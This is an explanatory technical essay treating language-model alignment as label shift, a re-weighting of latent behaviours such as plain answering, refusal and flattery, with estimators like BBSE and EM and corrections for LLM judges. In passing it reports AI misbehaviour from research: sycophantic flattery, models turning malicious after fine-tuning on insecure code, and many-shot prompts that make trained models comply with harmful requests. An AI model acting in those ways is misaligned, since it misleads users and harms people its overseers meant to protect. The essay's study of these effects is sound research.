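# Alignment as re-weighting a model's existing behaviours: what label-shift theory guarantees and what fine-tuning experiments show

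## Alignment as a change in the mix of behaviours

A large language model assigns probabilities to text. Given a prompt, it computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), draws one, appends it and repeats until the response ends. The probability of the whole response is the product of its token probabilities. For every prompt x, the model therefore has an output distribution, p(y|x), which gives the probabilities of all possible responses y and sums to one.

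In pretraining, developers train a language model to predict a vast amount of text, most of it written by humans. The result is called the base model. Developers then train it further using example conversations, human judgements of which response is better, or reinforcement learning, which rewards responses that score well. Alignment is the part of this further training that aims to make the responses helpful, honest and harmless.

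Physicians, trolls, schoolteachers and novelists all write text on the internet, and a base model can continue a document in the style of any of them. On one view of alignment, further training teaches the model little that is new and mostly changes how often it writes in each style. Stated precisely, this is the problem that statisticians who work on classifiers call label shift.

### The model as a mixture

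The precise statement writes the output distribution as a weighted sum:

p(y|x) = Σ_k p(k|x) p(y|x,k)

Each behaviour k is a distribution over responses, p(y|x,k). Its mixing weight, p(k|x), is the share of responses to x that come from it. One can read the formula as two steps, picking a behaviour according to the weights and then sampling a response from it. The weight of behaviour k before conditioning on any prompt is π_k.

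Suppose a model answers plainly 60% of the time, refuses 20% and flatters the user 20%, and its developer wants 80%, 15% and 5%. Dividing each target weight by its source weight gives the weight ratios w = (4/3, 3/4, 1/4), meaning a third more plain answers, a quarter fewer refusals and three quarters less flattery. If alignment only changes the mix of behaviours, these three ratios fully describe the change, and any flattering responses that remain are the same kind the model gave before.

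Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, built a small example of such a mixture, an imaginary encyclopedia with three equally common types of author. One type believes a set A of propositions, another believes a different set B, and the third believes everything in both, even where they contradict each other. A single author writes each article. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small neural network on them without author labels. Of the articles the network then produced, 31% fitted an A-author, 33% a B-author and 36% only the third type, close to the equal shares in the data. After five propositions, a linear classifier identified the author type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average internal state for A-articles, it produced A-type text 89% of the time.

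The mathematics for prompts comes from *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* by Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021). In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. For example, after "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the model completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". Xie and colleagues assume that every pretraining document starts with the draw of a latent concept, an unobserved variable that governs the rest of the text. The model's prediction is then an average over concepts, weighted by their probability given the prompt. With more examples, the weight of a wrong concept shrinks exponentially relative to the right one, provided the two are distinguishable. This means that the gap between their predictions, summed over the tokens of one example, exceeds an error term that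 comes from the unnatural format of prompts.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, write out what a prompt does to the weights when the mixture covers whole texts, prompt included. It is Bayes' rule:

p(k|x) = π_k p(x|k) / Σ_j π_j p(x|j)

A prompt that a flatterer's documents contain more often than other documents do will raise the weight of flattery.

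Real models fit this only roughly. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on eliciting prior beliefs from language models, cites experiments from the same year in which such models violated the martingale property. Roughly, a reasoner with this property cannot expect its own predictions to drift in a known direction. A Bayesian reasoner must have it when the order of the data carries no information. So the formula above is an idealisation of prompting, and there is no reason to expect it to hold more exactly for training.

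The step from prompting to training nonetheless matters most for alignment. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) take it most explicitly in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that pretraining teaches a model a distribution over personas, or characters, and that later training works like evidence about which character the assistant is. Personas that would have given the trained response gain weight, and the others lose it. They also describe a stricter version, in which fine-tuning is conditioning in the sense of probability theory, but judge it somewhat too strong for the evidence.

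### Label shift

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) introduces label shift with a hospital example. In August, someone trains a program to detect pneumonia from chest X-rays, using data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January, the program flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia has presumably become more common, but the lungs of patients with pneumonia look the same as they did in August. This is label shift: the frequency of each class changes, but the distribution of features within each class does not.

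The probability that a patient with a given symptom has the disease does change with prevalence. Suppose that 80% of pneumonia patients cough and 10% of everyone else does. If 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, a coughing patient has it with a probability of about 0.8%. If 5% have it, the probability is about 30%. A doctor who still assumed 0.8% at the higher prevalence would miss many cases.

Under covariate shift, by contrast, the frequency of the features changes while the probability of each class given the features stays the same. For example, a hospital may start to admit older patients while the risk at each age stays the same. Which assumption suits a problem depends largely on what causes what. Diseases cause symptoms, so it is natural to assume, as label shift does, that a disease's symptoms stay the same when its prevalence changes.

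For language models, the class is the behaviour and the features are the response. The source P is the current model, and the target Q is the desired model. The distribution p(y|x,k) of responses y that each behaviour k produces for a given prompt x stays fixed. In the mixture picture the behaviour produces the response, much as the disease produces the cough, so label shift is the more natural of the two assumptions. It also has the same effect on ambiguous cases. A reply that opens with "Great question" might come from flattery or mere politeness, and once flattery drops from 20% to 5%, politeness becomes a more likely explanation.

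In the hospital example, a doctor can establish who really had pneumonia, but nobody observes which behaviour produced a language model's response, and the set of behaviours may itself be a guess. Label shift with an unobserved class like this is called latent concept shift.

### One set of weights, or one for each prompt

The running example so far has ignored the prompt, but a real model flatters more on some prompts than on others. The convenient case is the one in which a single set of ratios serves them all:

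q(k|x) = w_k p(k|x) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_j w_j p(j|x)

The divisor Z(x) only makes the new weights sum to one. This relation holds if alignment changes how common each behaviour is overall, from π_k to w_k π_k, but doesn't change how likely each prompt is under each behaviour, p(x|k). Bayes' rule then gives the same factor w_k at every prompt. Strict conditioning on the training data would have the same effect, because the data would multiply each behaviour's weight by a factor that doesn't depend on later prompts.

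Applying w = (4/3, 3/4, 1/4) to three prompts gives the following shares, before and after.

| Prompt | Answers plainly | Refuses | Flatters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hint either way | 60% → 80% | 20% → 15% | 20% → 5% |
| User shares a poem | 30% → 64% | 10% → 12% | 60% → 24% |
| Request for dangerous instructions | 30% → 46% | 60% → 51% | 10% → 3% |

The poem still draws more flattery than other prompts do, because shared ratios preserve the pull of the prompt. What they fix is the change in the odds. On every row, the odds of a plain answer over a flattering one rise by the same factor, 16/3. (Refusals of the poet go up slightly although their ratio is below one, since flattery has given up so much room.)

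The developer wanted fewer refusals overall, but the last row shows that the shared ratios also reduce refusals of dangerous requests. A developer who wants more refusals of dangerous requests and fewer elsewhere can either let each prompt have its own ratios or redefine the behaviours. The new list could include, say, an assistant who refuses dangerous requests and answers the rest, and the developer could then raise that behaviour's weight for every prompt. Whether shared ratios suffice therefore depends partly on the model and partly on how the behaviours are defined.

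Separate weights for each prompt leave far more to estimate. With three behaviours, ratios shared across prompts leave two free parameters, because the target weights must sum to one. Separate ratios for each of a thousand prompts leave two thousand, and estimates from the first 999 prompts give no information about the last.

Researchers disagree on which case applies to instruction tuning, the stage that trains a model to follow requests. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe base models with the same mixture formula and argue that instruction tuning makes the speaker's personality largely independent of the context. That is incompatible with shared ratios. Suppose one prompt gives a persona a weight of 60% and another gives it 6%, while the tuned model gives it 5% on both. The persona's odds have then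 fallen almost thirtyfold on the first prompt but only slightly on the second. Marks and colleagues, by contrast, expect the context to keep shifting the assistant's persona after training, as shared ratios would allow. They point to prompts containing many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, which can make a trained model comply too.

Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, give another reason to doubt a universal correction. They study questions whose wording favours one answer, such as what evidence supports the view that the flavouring MSG is harmful, and try to counteract that bias by adding a fixed direction to the model's internal activations. They argue that different phrasings shift the weights of several latent concepts at once, so the strength of the correction, and even its sign, has to vary from prompt to prompt. They want the model to give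 a balanced answer however the user phrases the question, which shared ratios alone would not guarantee.

Even the shared case is a little more than label shift. Under label shift alone, if flatterers became rarer, the prompts that go with flattery would become rarer too, but users keep typing the same prompts. *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited* (Tasche, 2026) covers this case. In a factorizable joint shift, the ratio of target to source probability is a function of the features times a function of the class, and any such shift amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift. If the features include the prompt and the prompts stay as common as before, the ratio is w_k times 1/Z(x), which has this form. The label shift changes how common the behaviours are, and the covariate shift restores the prompts to their old frequencies, so only the label shift remains within any single prompt.

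### What re-weighting requires and what it can reach

Lipton and colleagues need three conditions to recover the new class frequencies, and all three carry over.

The ratios describe the difference between the two models only if training doesn't change the behaviours themselves, such as what a refusal or a flattering reply looks like. This condition can fail. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning on harmful data shifts weight between personas and also damages the model's capacity to keep personas distinct and coherent. Its evidence is that models answering questionnaires as various characters portrayed those characters with less nuance after harmful fine-tuning.

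Every behaviour that the target uses must also have positive weight in the source, because zero multiplied by any ratio is still zero. Marks and colleagues give an example that probably violates this condition. No persona in the pretraining data knows Anthropic's syntax for calling software tools, so the model has to learn it later. They do not count this against their own account, since the assistant can remain a persona that has learned a new skill, but it is an exception to the stricter claim that only the weights change.

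Finally, a behaviour classifier must be able to tell the behaviours apart. The classifier, which can be a model or a person, reads a response and names the behaviour behind it, and may make mistakes. Its confusion matrix records how often it reports behaviour i when the true behaviour is j, and Lipton and colleagues require this matrix to be invertible. If the classifier gives the same mix of reports for polite refusals as for flattery, two columns are equal and the matrix is not invertible. A developer could then replace one behaviour with the other without changing how often the classifier reports each behaviour.

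If the behaviours are fixed, the reachable distributions are the sums Σ_k a_k p(y|x,k) with non-negative weights a_k that add up to one. Together they form the convex hull of the behaviours. With three behaviours, this is a triangle with pure plain answering, pure refusal and pure flattery at its corners. The source (60, 20, 20) and the target (80, 15, 5) are both points inside it.

No mix of behaviours can make a response more likely than it is under the behaviour that produces it most often. If none of the three behaviours produces answers in Welsh, no mix of them does, and if at most 2% of each behaviour's responses express uncertainty, the same limit holds for every mix. Targets that exceed such limits lie outside the span, and statistical tests can sometimes detect them.

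Blends are a less obvious case, because a mixture draws each response from a single behaviour. It does not combine the physician's knowledge with the novelist's prose in one reply. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the characteristics, such as values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. It describes the hypothesis that training assembles the assistant from fragments of many speakers rather than copying it from one. If that is right, and if the behaviours are whole speakers, the assistant may well lie outside their span even though every fragment came from the pretraining data.

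### Why the description can be empty

Wolf and colleagues note that one can write any language model as a mixture by introducing latent variables, such as the sources of its training text. So calling a model a mixture of behaviours does not, on its own, rule anything out.

At one extreme, every possible response is its own behaviour. A standard language model gives every string of tokens some positive probability, so every target is then a re-weighting of the source, even a model trained to produce gibberish. At the other extreme, everything the model does is a single behaviour, so there is nothing to re-weight and every change counts as new.

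Keeping the list short does not fully solve this problem. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) shows how to move part of one component into another without changing the total. Suppose, in the running example, that somebody classifies half of the flattery as "answers plainly". That behaviour now has a weight of 70%, and one in seven of its responses flatters. Refusals keep their 20%, and the behaviour still labelled flattery has 10%. The model's responses have not changed, but re-weighting can no longer reach the target of 80% plain answers, 15% refusals and 5% flattery. It would need weights of about 93% on the first behaviour, 15% on refusals and minus 8% on flattery, and weights cannot be negative.

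So the same target can be inside the span under one description and outside it under another. Statisticians exclude the second description by assuming irreducibility, which says that no component contains a share of another. But nobody observes the components, and Kanamori, Hirose and Yamamoto (2026), in *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence*, point out that the mixed data alone cannot, in general, verify the assumption. For language models, Kim and Torr go further and do not require latent concepts to be interpretable, identifiable or even possible to list. This is harmless for their purpose of motivating a method, because the method can be judged by how well it works. But as a theory of what alignment does, a mixture over concepts that cannot be listed could be made to fit any result.

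A reader raised this worry about personas in a LessWrong comment on *the persona selection model*. Models that had learned to write insecure code turned malicious in unrelated conversations, and the post cites this as evidence for personas because malice goes with planting vulnerabilities. The reader objected that personas could have explained benign models just as well, since most people who write insecure code are merely careless, and wanted surprising predictions made in advance. A co-author replied that the training examples look too egregious for carelessness, and that the relevant measure is the rise in malice over the original model, which removes the base rates from the comparison. The reply is reasonable for that experiment, but it depends on knowing how the persona that writes such code behaves elsewhere, which the two disagreed about.

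The re-weighting view makes a testable claim only if the behaviours are few and someone specifies them before looking at the target. Andreas's encyclopedia meets that standard because he chose the three authors himself. For a commercial model, a researcher would have to fix the list of behaviours and a way of recognising each one in the base model, then test whether a few ratios reproduce what the aligned model does on prompts that weren't used to choose those ratios. With three behaviours and the same weights for every prompt, two numbers would have to account for all the aligned model's responses to those prompts, and they could easily fail to.

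## Estimating a mix of behaviours with an imperfect classifier

Suppose a developer has a collection of responses that show the desired mix of behaviours, such as example conversations for fine-tuning or the outputs of a model that somebody else has aligned. Nobody has recorded which behaviour produced each response, so the weight ratios are unknown. Reading thousands of responses takes a lot of work, and an automatic classifier makes mistakes. But those mistakes follow a pattern, which the developer can measure and correct for. Lipton and colleagues' method for doing this, Black Box Shift Estimation (BBSE), needs a sample of source responses with known behaviours, a sample of target responses with unknown behaviours, and a classifier to run on both.

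### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

In the running example, the source has 60% plain answers, 20% refusals and 20% flattery, and the target has 80%, 15% and 5%. Suppose the developer has measured this confusion matrix on the source:

| Classifier reports | True plain answer | True refusal | True flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 90% | 5% | 20% |
| Refusal | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| Flattery | 5% | 5% | 75% |

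On the target, the classifier then labels 73.75% of responses as plain answers, 17.75% as refusals and 8.5% as flattery. The flattery figure is too high mainly because plain answers are so common that mislabelling even a small fraction of them adds 4 points. Mislabelled refusals add another 0.75, and only 3.75 of the 8.5 points are actual flattery.

The classifier labels 75% of real flattery as flattery, along with 5% of everything else. If the true share of flattery is s, the reported share is 0.75s + 0.05(1 − s), or 0.05 + 0.70s. Setting this equal to the reported share of 0.085 gives s = 5%. The same calculation for refusals gives 0.05 + 0.85s = 0.1775, so s = 15%, and plain answers make up the remaining 80%.

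The general argument is just as short. Let C_ij be the entry of the confusion matrix for report i and true behaviour j, and let r_i be the share of target responses that the classifier reports as i. The classifier sees only the response, and label shift leaves each behaviour's responses unchanged, so it makes the same mistakes at the same rates on the target as on the source. Adding up over the true behaviours gives

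r_i = Σ_j C_ij w_j π_j

The reported mix is therefore the confusion matrix times the true mix, and multiplying the reported mix by the inverse matrix recovers the true one. Dividing by the source weights π_j then gives the ratios w_j. (Lipton and colleagues multiply each column of the matrix by its source weight beforehand, so that the inversion yields the ratios directly.)

Without the correction, the developer would also underestimate how much flattery fell. The rate measured by the classifier drops from 19% on the source to 8.5% on the target, which is 45% of its old level, while the true rate drops to 25% of its old level.

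The derivation uses all three conditions from the previous section. Because the behaviours stay fixed, the developer can measure the matrix on the source and apply it to the target. Positive source weights keep the ratios finite, and an invertible matrix makes the solution unique. If the target contains a behaviour missing from the list, the inversion still returns an answer, but the answer is wrong.

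The classifier does not have to be accurate. One that always swapped the labels for refusals and flattery would work as well as a perfect one, because its errors are completely predictable. The method fails only if the distribution of labels the classifier gives one behaviour is a linear combination of the distributions it gives other behaviours. Even then, using the classifier's probabilities instead of its labels may distinguish the behaviours.

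When a developer pools many prompts, the mix of prompts on which the model flatters changes slightly after fine-tuning, even if the prompts stay the same and share the same ratios. If the classifier detects flattery about poems more easily than flattery about business plans, its overall error rates for flattery change too, even though flattery on each prompt looks the same as before. The developer then needs a separate matrix for each kind of prompt, or a classifier whose error rates don't depend on the prompt.

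Buck and Gart published this estimator in epidemiology in 1966, and Saerens and colleagues (2002) and Forman (2008) revisited it. Lipton and colleagues learned of this work after submitting their paper. Their contribution was to prove guarantees for the estimator and apply it to data such as images, where the features vastly outnumber the classes. They also derived a test for whether the mix has changed. Under the three assumptions, the true mix changes if and only if the mix reported by the classifier does, so comparing the reported mixes in two samples is enough.

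### How large the error is

Lipton and colleagues prove that BBSE is consistent, meaning that the estimated ratios converge to the true ones with probability one as both samples grow without limit. In the running example, with 1,000 target responses and a known confusion matrix, the reported share of flattery has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points. The correction divides by 0.70, so the estimate of true flattery has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 2.5% to 7.5%. A perfect classifier would reduce the standard error to 0.7 points. To match that with the imperfect classifier, the developer would need over three times as many responses.

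However, the developer has to estimate the matrix. Using 200 labelled responses of each behaviour to do so raises the standard error on flattery from 1.3 to 2.2 points. Almost all the increase comes from one entry, the rate at which the classifier mislabels plain answers as flattery, because plain answers make up 80% of the target. Dividing the same 600 labels into 400 plain answers and 100 responses of each other behaviour would reduce the standard error to 1.9 points.

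The general bound has the same ingredients. Let n be the number of labelled source responses, m the number of unlabelled target responses and k the number of behaviours. Let σ be the smallest eigenvalue of the confusion matrix after multiplying each column by its source weight. If n exceeds 80 log(n)/σ², then with probability at least 1 − 3k/n¹⁰ − 2k/m¹⁰,

‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (c/σ²) · (‖w‖² log(n)/n + k log(m)/m)

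Here ŵ is the vector of estimated ratios, ‖·‖² is the sum of a vector's squared entries, and c is a constant. The part with n reflects uncertainty about the confusion matrix, and the part with m reflects uncertainty about the reported mix. Collecting more target responses can't make up for a poorly measured matrix, or vice versa. Ignoring the logarithms, doubling either sample halves its part.

The factor ‖w‖² depends on the direction of the shift as well as its size. It is 3 if nothing changes and 2.4 in the running example, where the most common behaviour became even more common. If flattery rose from 20% to 80% instead, its ratio would be 4 and ‖w‖² would be at least 16. For a behaviour that rose from 1% to 80%, ‖w‖² would be at least 6,400. So the bound is weakest when alignment promotes something the base model rarely does. Any uncertainty about how the classifier treats that behaviour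 then affects most of the target.

The eigenvalue σ measures how well the classifier separates the behaviours. For a perfect classifier it equals the smallest source weight, which is 0.2 here. The classifier in the example lowers it to about 0.145, which nearly doubles 1/σ². If the classifier cannot distinguish two behaviours, σ is zero and the bound is infinite. A rare behaviour also makes σ small, however good the classifier, because estimating its ratio means dividing by a small number. Its share of the target is easier to estimate. Lipton and colleagues give a separate bound for the shares, in which the squared error of the ratios is multiplied by at most the square of the largest source weight (0.36 here).

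The bound shows how the error scales, but its constants are far too pessimistic for planning a study. In the running example, it applies only with at least about 40,000 labelled source responses. The constant in the proof is 80, so with 50,000 source and 1,000 target responses the bound on the squared error is about 80, while the actual expected squared error is about 0.01.

### Maximum likelihood and calibration

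BBSE uses only the classifier's labels, so it treats a response that the classifier rates 99% likely to be flattery the same as one it rates 55% likely, although the first is much stronger evidence. The main alternative uses the classifier's full probabilities to choose the ratios that make the target responses most probable. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, call this maximum likelihood label shift and explain when it works.

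Let f_k(y) be the classifier's probability that a source response y came from behaviour k. If these probabilities are right, re-weighting the behaviours multiplies the probability of y by Σ_k w_k f_k(y). For m target responses y_1 to y_m, the best ratios therefore maximise

(1/m) Σ_i log Σ_k w_k f_k(y_i)

subject to w_k ≥ 0 and Σ_k π_k w_k = 1. The logarithm of a linear function is concave, so this objective has no misleading local peaks.

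Saerens and colleagues had introduced a simple way to find the maximum in 2002, the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. It starts from the source weights and alternates between two steps:

1. For each response, multiply each f_k(y) by the current estimate of behaviour k's target weight divided by its source weight, and rescale the results to sum to one.
2. Average these probabilities over all the responses. The averages are the new estimates of the target weights.

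For example, suppose the developer has only labels and uses the confusion matrix to turn each one into probabilities. On the source, 15 of the 19 points of reported flattery are real, so a response labelled "flattery" has a 79% chance of being flattery. With the reported mix from the running example, the first round lowers the estimate of flattery from 20% to 12.5%. The next two rounds lower it to 9.1% and 7.5%, and it keeps falling towards 5%. At 5%, a response labelled "flattery" has only a 44% chance of being flattery and a 47% chance of being a plain answer.

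If the classifier is overconfident and always gives its chosen label a probability of 100%, EM stops after one round at the raw counts, 73.75%, 17.75% and 8.5%. It makes no correction because it treats every chosen label as certain. Neural networks are often overconfident unless someone adjusts their probabilities after training. Earlier experiments that Garg and colleagues cite found maximum likelihood worse than BBSE without such an adjustment and much better with it.

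Garg and colleagues prove that the true ratios are the unique maximum, and that the estimate from a finite sample converges to them with probability one as the sample grows, if two conditions hold. First, the classifier is calibrated on the source, meaning that among all responses to which it gives the same full list of probabilities, each behaviour occurs exactly as often as the list indicates. Calibrating each behaviour's probability separately is not enough. Second, the distributions of these lists are linearly independent across behaviours, so no behaviour's distribution is a linear combination of the others'.

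For a calibrated classifier, linear independence is equivalent to BBSE's condition that the confusion matrix is invertible, if the matrix uses predicted probabilities rather than predicted labels. So maximum likelihood can separate only behaviours that this version of BBSE can also separate. Maximum likelihood makes better use of the data, but only if the classifier is calibrated.

By their bound, the error in the ratios is at most a sampling error, which shrinks like 1/√m, plus a term proportional to the classifier's calibration error on the source. More target responses reduce only the sampling error. Recalibrating the classifier's probabilities on n labelled source responses reduces the calibration error at a rate of 1/√n, but only down to the lowest error the chosen recalibration method can achieve.

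In experiments on simulated data, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small images of objects), maximum likelihood with calibrated probabilities had 2 to 10 times lower mean squared error than BBSE, depending on the size of the shift. Garg and colleagues also ran maximum likelihood on labels converted through the confusion matrix, as in the example above. This did about as well as BBSE, so the advantage came from the finer probabilities and not from the change of objective.

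A language model that has seen no labelled examples of the task may not be calibrated well enough to serve as the classifier in EM. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) reports the class mix implied by such models' own probabilities. On CLINC150, a set of requests to a virtual assistant, the implied mix was within 3.3 percentage points of the true one for every model. It was off by 17 to 38 points on a set of financial news sentences and by 23 to 27 on a set of hateful and ordinary posts. These distances are the share of cases that would have to change class to turn one mix into the other. The whole shift from source to target in the running example is 20 points, so a developer who used such probabilities in EM without correcting them could make an error larger than the change being measured. BBSE avoids this problem because it measures the classifier's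 errors directly.

### Limits on any method, and newer estimators

Maity, Sun and Banerjee (2020), in *Minimax Optimal Approaches to the Label Shift Problem*, asked how well any method could possibly do in the worst case. They studied two classes and measured the excess risk, meaning how many more mistakes an adapted classifier makes on the target than the best possible classifier would. With n labelled source cases and m unlabelled target cases, the lowest achievable excess risk shrinks at the rate

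max(n^(−2α/(2α+d)), 1/m)^((1+β)/2)

where d is the number of features, α (at most 1) describes how smoothly the probability of the features varies within each class, and β is larger when fewer cases are hard to classify. The matching approach of Lipton and colleagues achieves this rate, so no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

The result concerns the adapted classifier, not the ratios, but it helps show which part of the problem is hard. The 1/m term comes from learning the new mix, and it matches BBSE's rate apart from the logarithm. The term with n comes from learning what each class looks like. With ten features and α = 1, halving that term takes 64 times as much source data, whereas halving 1/m takes only twice as many target cases. BBSE needs only the error rates of an existing classifier, so its bound does not get worse with the number of features, which matters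 for text because text has an enormous number of them.

Within these limits, researchers have improved on both basic methods. RLLS, a regularised variant of BBSE, penalises ratios that differ from 1. This makes the estimates less sensitive to noise in the confusion matrix but pulls them towards no change. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) propose LEIP in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*. LEIP first counts the labels of the responses that the classifier is most confident about. It then takes the rest in order of decreasing confidence, adjusting each response's probabilities to the running count before adding its label to the count. The table shows the mean squared errors they report for the ratios on CIFAR-10, in thousandths, under a severe shift in which a few classes dominate the target. They used 2,500 labelled examples for calibration and for the confusion matrix.

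| Method | No calibration | One scale for all classes, a separate shift for each | Separate scale and shift for each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting labels | 50.1 | – | – |
| RLLS | 5.3 | 4.7 | 4.1 |
| EM | 14.1 | 3.2 | 0.9 |
| LEIP | 12.6 | 2.1 | 0.8 |

Calibration matters far more than the choice between EM and LEIP. RLLS is the best of the four methods without calibration, but the worst of the three that correct for errors once calibration is applied.

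A mix is harder to estimate when it contains many behaviours. Kimura (2025), in *Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry*, treats both the matrix and the target mix as uncertain, and assumes that similar classes have similar weights and that a classifier mistakes other classes for them at similar rates. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the absolute errors in the estimated shares summed to 0.112 for BBSE, 0.052 for maximum likelihood and 0.025 for Kimura's method. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred, they summed to 1.62, 0.71 and 0.22. The maximum possible sum is 2, so plain BBSE was close to useless on CIFAR-100. A developer who described a model as a mixture of a hundred personas could expect similar difficulty unless it was clear which personas resemble each other.

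*Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (Hu, 2025) adds a prior distribution over the target mix to EM and learns the prior's parameters along with the mix. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, this reduced the KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, by up to 40% compared with the best earlier methods. A version that processes the data as a stream reduced it by up to 12%.

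Most of these methods return a single best estimate. *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints* (Li, Han and Ma, 2026) instead computes a range for each ratio that is valid for finite samples. The method puts a confidence interval around every entry of the confusion matrix and every reported share, then keeps all the ratios compatible with some choice of values inside those intervals. Linear inequalities define this set, so linear programming can find the smallest and largest possible value of each ratio. An earlier method carried the intervals through the matrix inversion step by step, which inflated them. With 200 or more classes, its ranges were typically about 1,900 times as wide.

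Li and colleagues also show what can go wrong if one ignores the uncertainty in BBSE's estimates. They used the estimates to build sets of labels that should contain the true label 90% of the time, but under the most extreme shifts the sets contained it less often.

In nearly all these experiments, researchers created the shift by resampling a dataset, so the label-shift assumption held by construction. One exception, from Li and colleagues, used driving images from Singapore as the source and from Boston as the target. Even with the true ratios, the prediction sets contained the right label less than 90% of the time, probably because objects look different in the two cities. Fine-tuning a language model may well be closer to this case than to resampling a dataset.

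### Language models as judges

Developers already use imperfect classifiers to measure what language models do. They commonly have one language model judge another's responses and publish the share that it calls correct, harmful or better than a rival's. Since 2025, several groups have applied the old epidemiological correction to such figures. In its two-class form, it is known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model judges:

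true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the judge recognises, and specificity is the share of other cases that it correctly rejects. For flattery in the running example, they are 0.75 and 0.95, so the formula gives (0.085 − 0.05)/0.70 = 5%, which matches the calculation by hand. The denominator is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, in which case the formula would divide by zero. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), which proposes a maximum-likelihood method with constraints on the judge's errors, notes that the Rogan–Gladen estimator assumes a judge better than random guessing.

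In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out that the bias of a raw score depends on the true rate. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity overstates a model's accuracy when the true figure is below 75% and understates it when the true figure is above 75%, so raw scores make models look more alike than they are. The researchers tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better response. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs of responses, and the researchers used a random tenth of the human votes to measure its errors. The correction reduced the bias for all six models, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

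Lee and colleagues also show why the Rogan–Gladen estimator suits label shift. Prediction-powered inference, a popular alternative, takes the average difference between the true labels and the judge's on a labelled sample and adds it to the judge's score. This works if the labelled sample has the same true rate as the responses under study, which isn't the case in the running example. 20% of the source responses are flattery and the classifier labels 19% as flattery, so the method would add one point to the target's 8.5% and give 9.5% instead of 5%. The Rogan–Gladen estimator needs only the judge's error rates to stay the same. For judges with more than two categories, Lee and colleagues invert the confusion matrix exactly as BBSE does. In a simulation with 1,000 papers and six grades, the judge gave "weak accept" to 312 papers on average when the true number was 250, and the correction reduced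 this to 265.

The correction needs human labels, which the developer could instead use to count the behaviour directly in a random sample of target responses. Lee and colleagues derive when a corrected judge with unlimited responses gives a better estimate than this direct count. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 85% when the true rate is 50%. The condition is stricter for rare behaviours, requiring about 96% at a true rate of 5%. None of the seven judges they examined met it on Chatbot Arena, although GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. For a rare behaviour such as the remaining flattery, a few hundred careful human labels may therefore be more useful than any number of automatic ones. The correction is most useful when the developer can reuse the same error rates for many models.

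Reusing a judge's error rates across models is risky, though. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, with two other language models as judges. On biology questions, one judge had a Youden's J of 0.18 for Gemma's answers, so it could barely tell the right ones from the wrong ones, but 0.53 for Qwen's. On mathematics, the same judge's values were 0.64 and 0.67. Fiedler found that applying one model's error rates to both can reverse a comparison, so that the better model appears worse with high apparent confidence. In simulations with a large enough difference in J, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the raw one. Measuring the judge's errors separately for each model removes this bias but requires new labels for each one.

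The same problem could arise between a model before and after alignment, even if the judge never changes. Suppose training makes flattery subtler, so that the share caught by the classifier in the running example falls from 75% to 50%. With the old matrix, the developer would estimate 3.2% flattery instead of the true 5%. If training instead made plain answers friendlier, so that the share mistaken for flattery rose from 5% to 8%, the estimate would be 8.4%. When a behaviour is rare, a small change in how the common behaviours look can distort the estimate more than a large change in how the rare one looks.

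Both cases violate label shift, because the responses within a behaviour have changed. Labelling some target responses therefore tests the label-shift assumption as well as improving the estimate. If the confusion matrix on the target clearly differs from the one on the source, and the prompts are comparable, training has changed more than the behaviours' weights. Researchers often skip this check. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares AI and human reviews of scientific papers, applies the Rogan–Gladen correction to 65,704 pairs that a language model had classified as similar or not. The model's sensitivity was 87% and its specificity 97%, but the labelled sample contained no pairs of human reviews. The paper calls the assumption that the error rates carry over to such pairs "plausible but untested".

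### From estimated ratios to a trained model

All these guarantees concern the estimate of the ratios. None of them implies that training will produce a model with those ratios.

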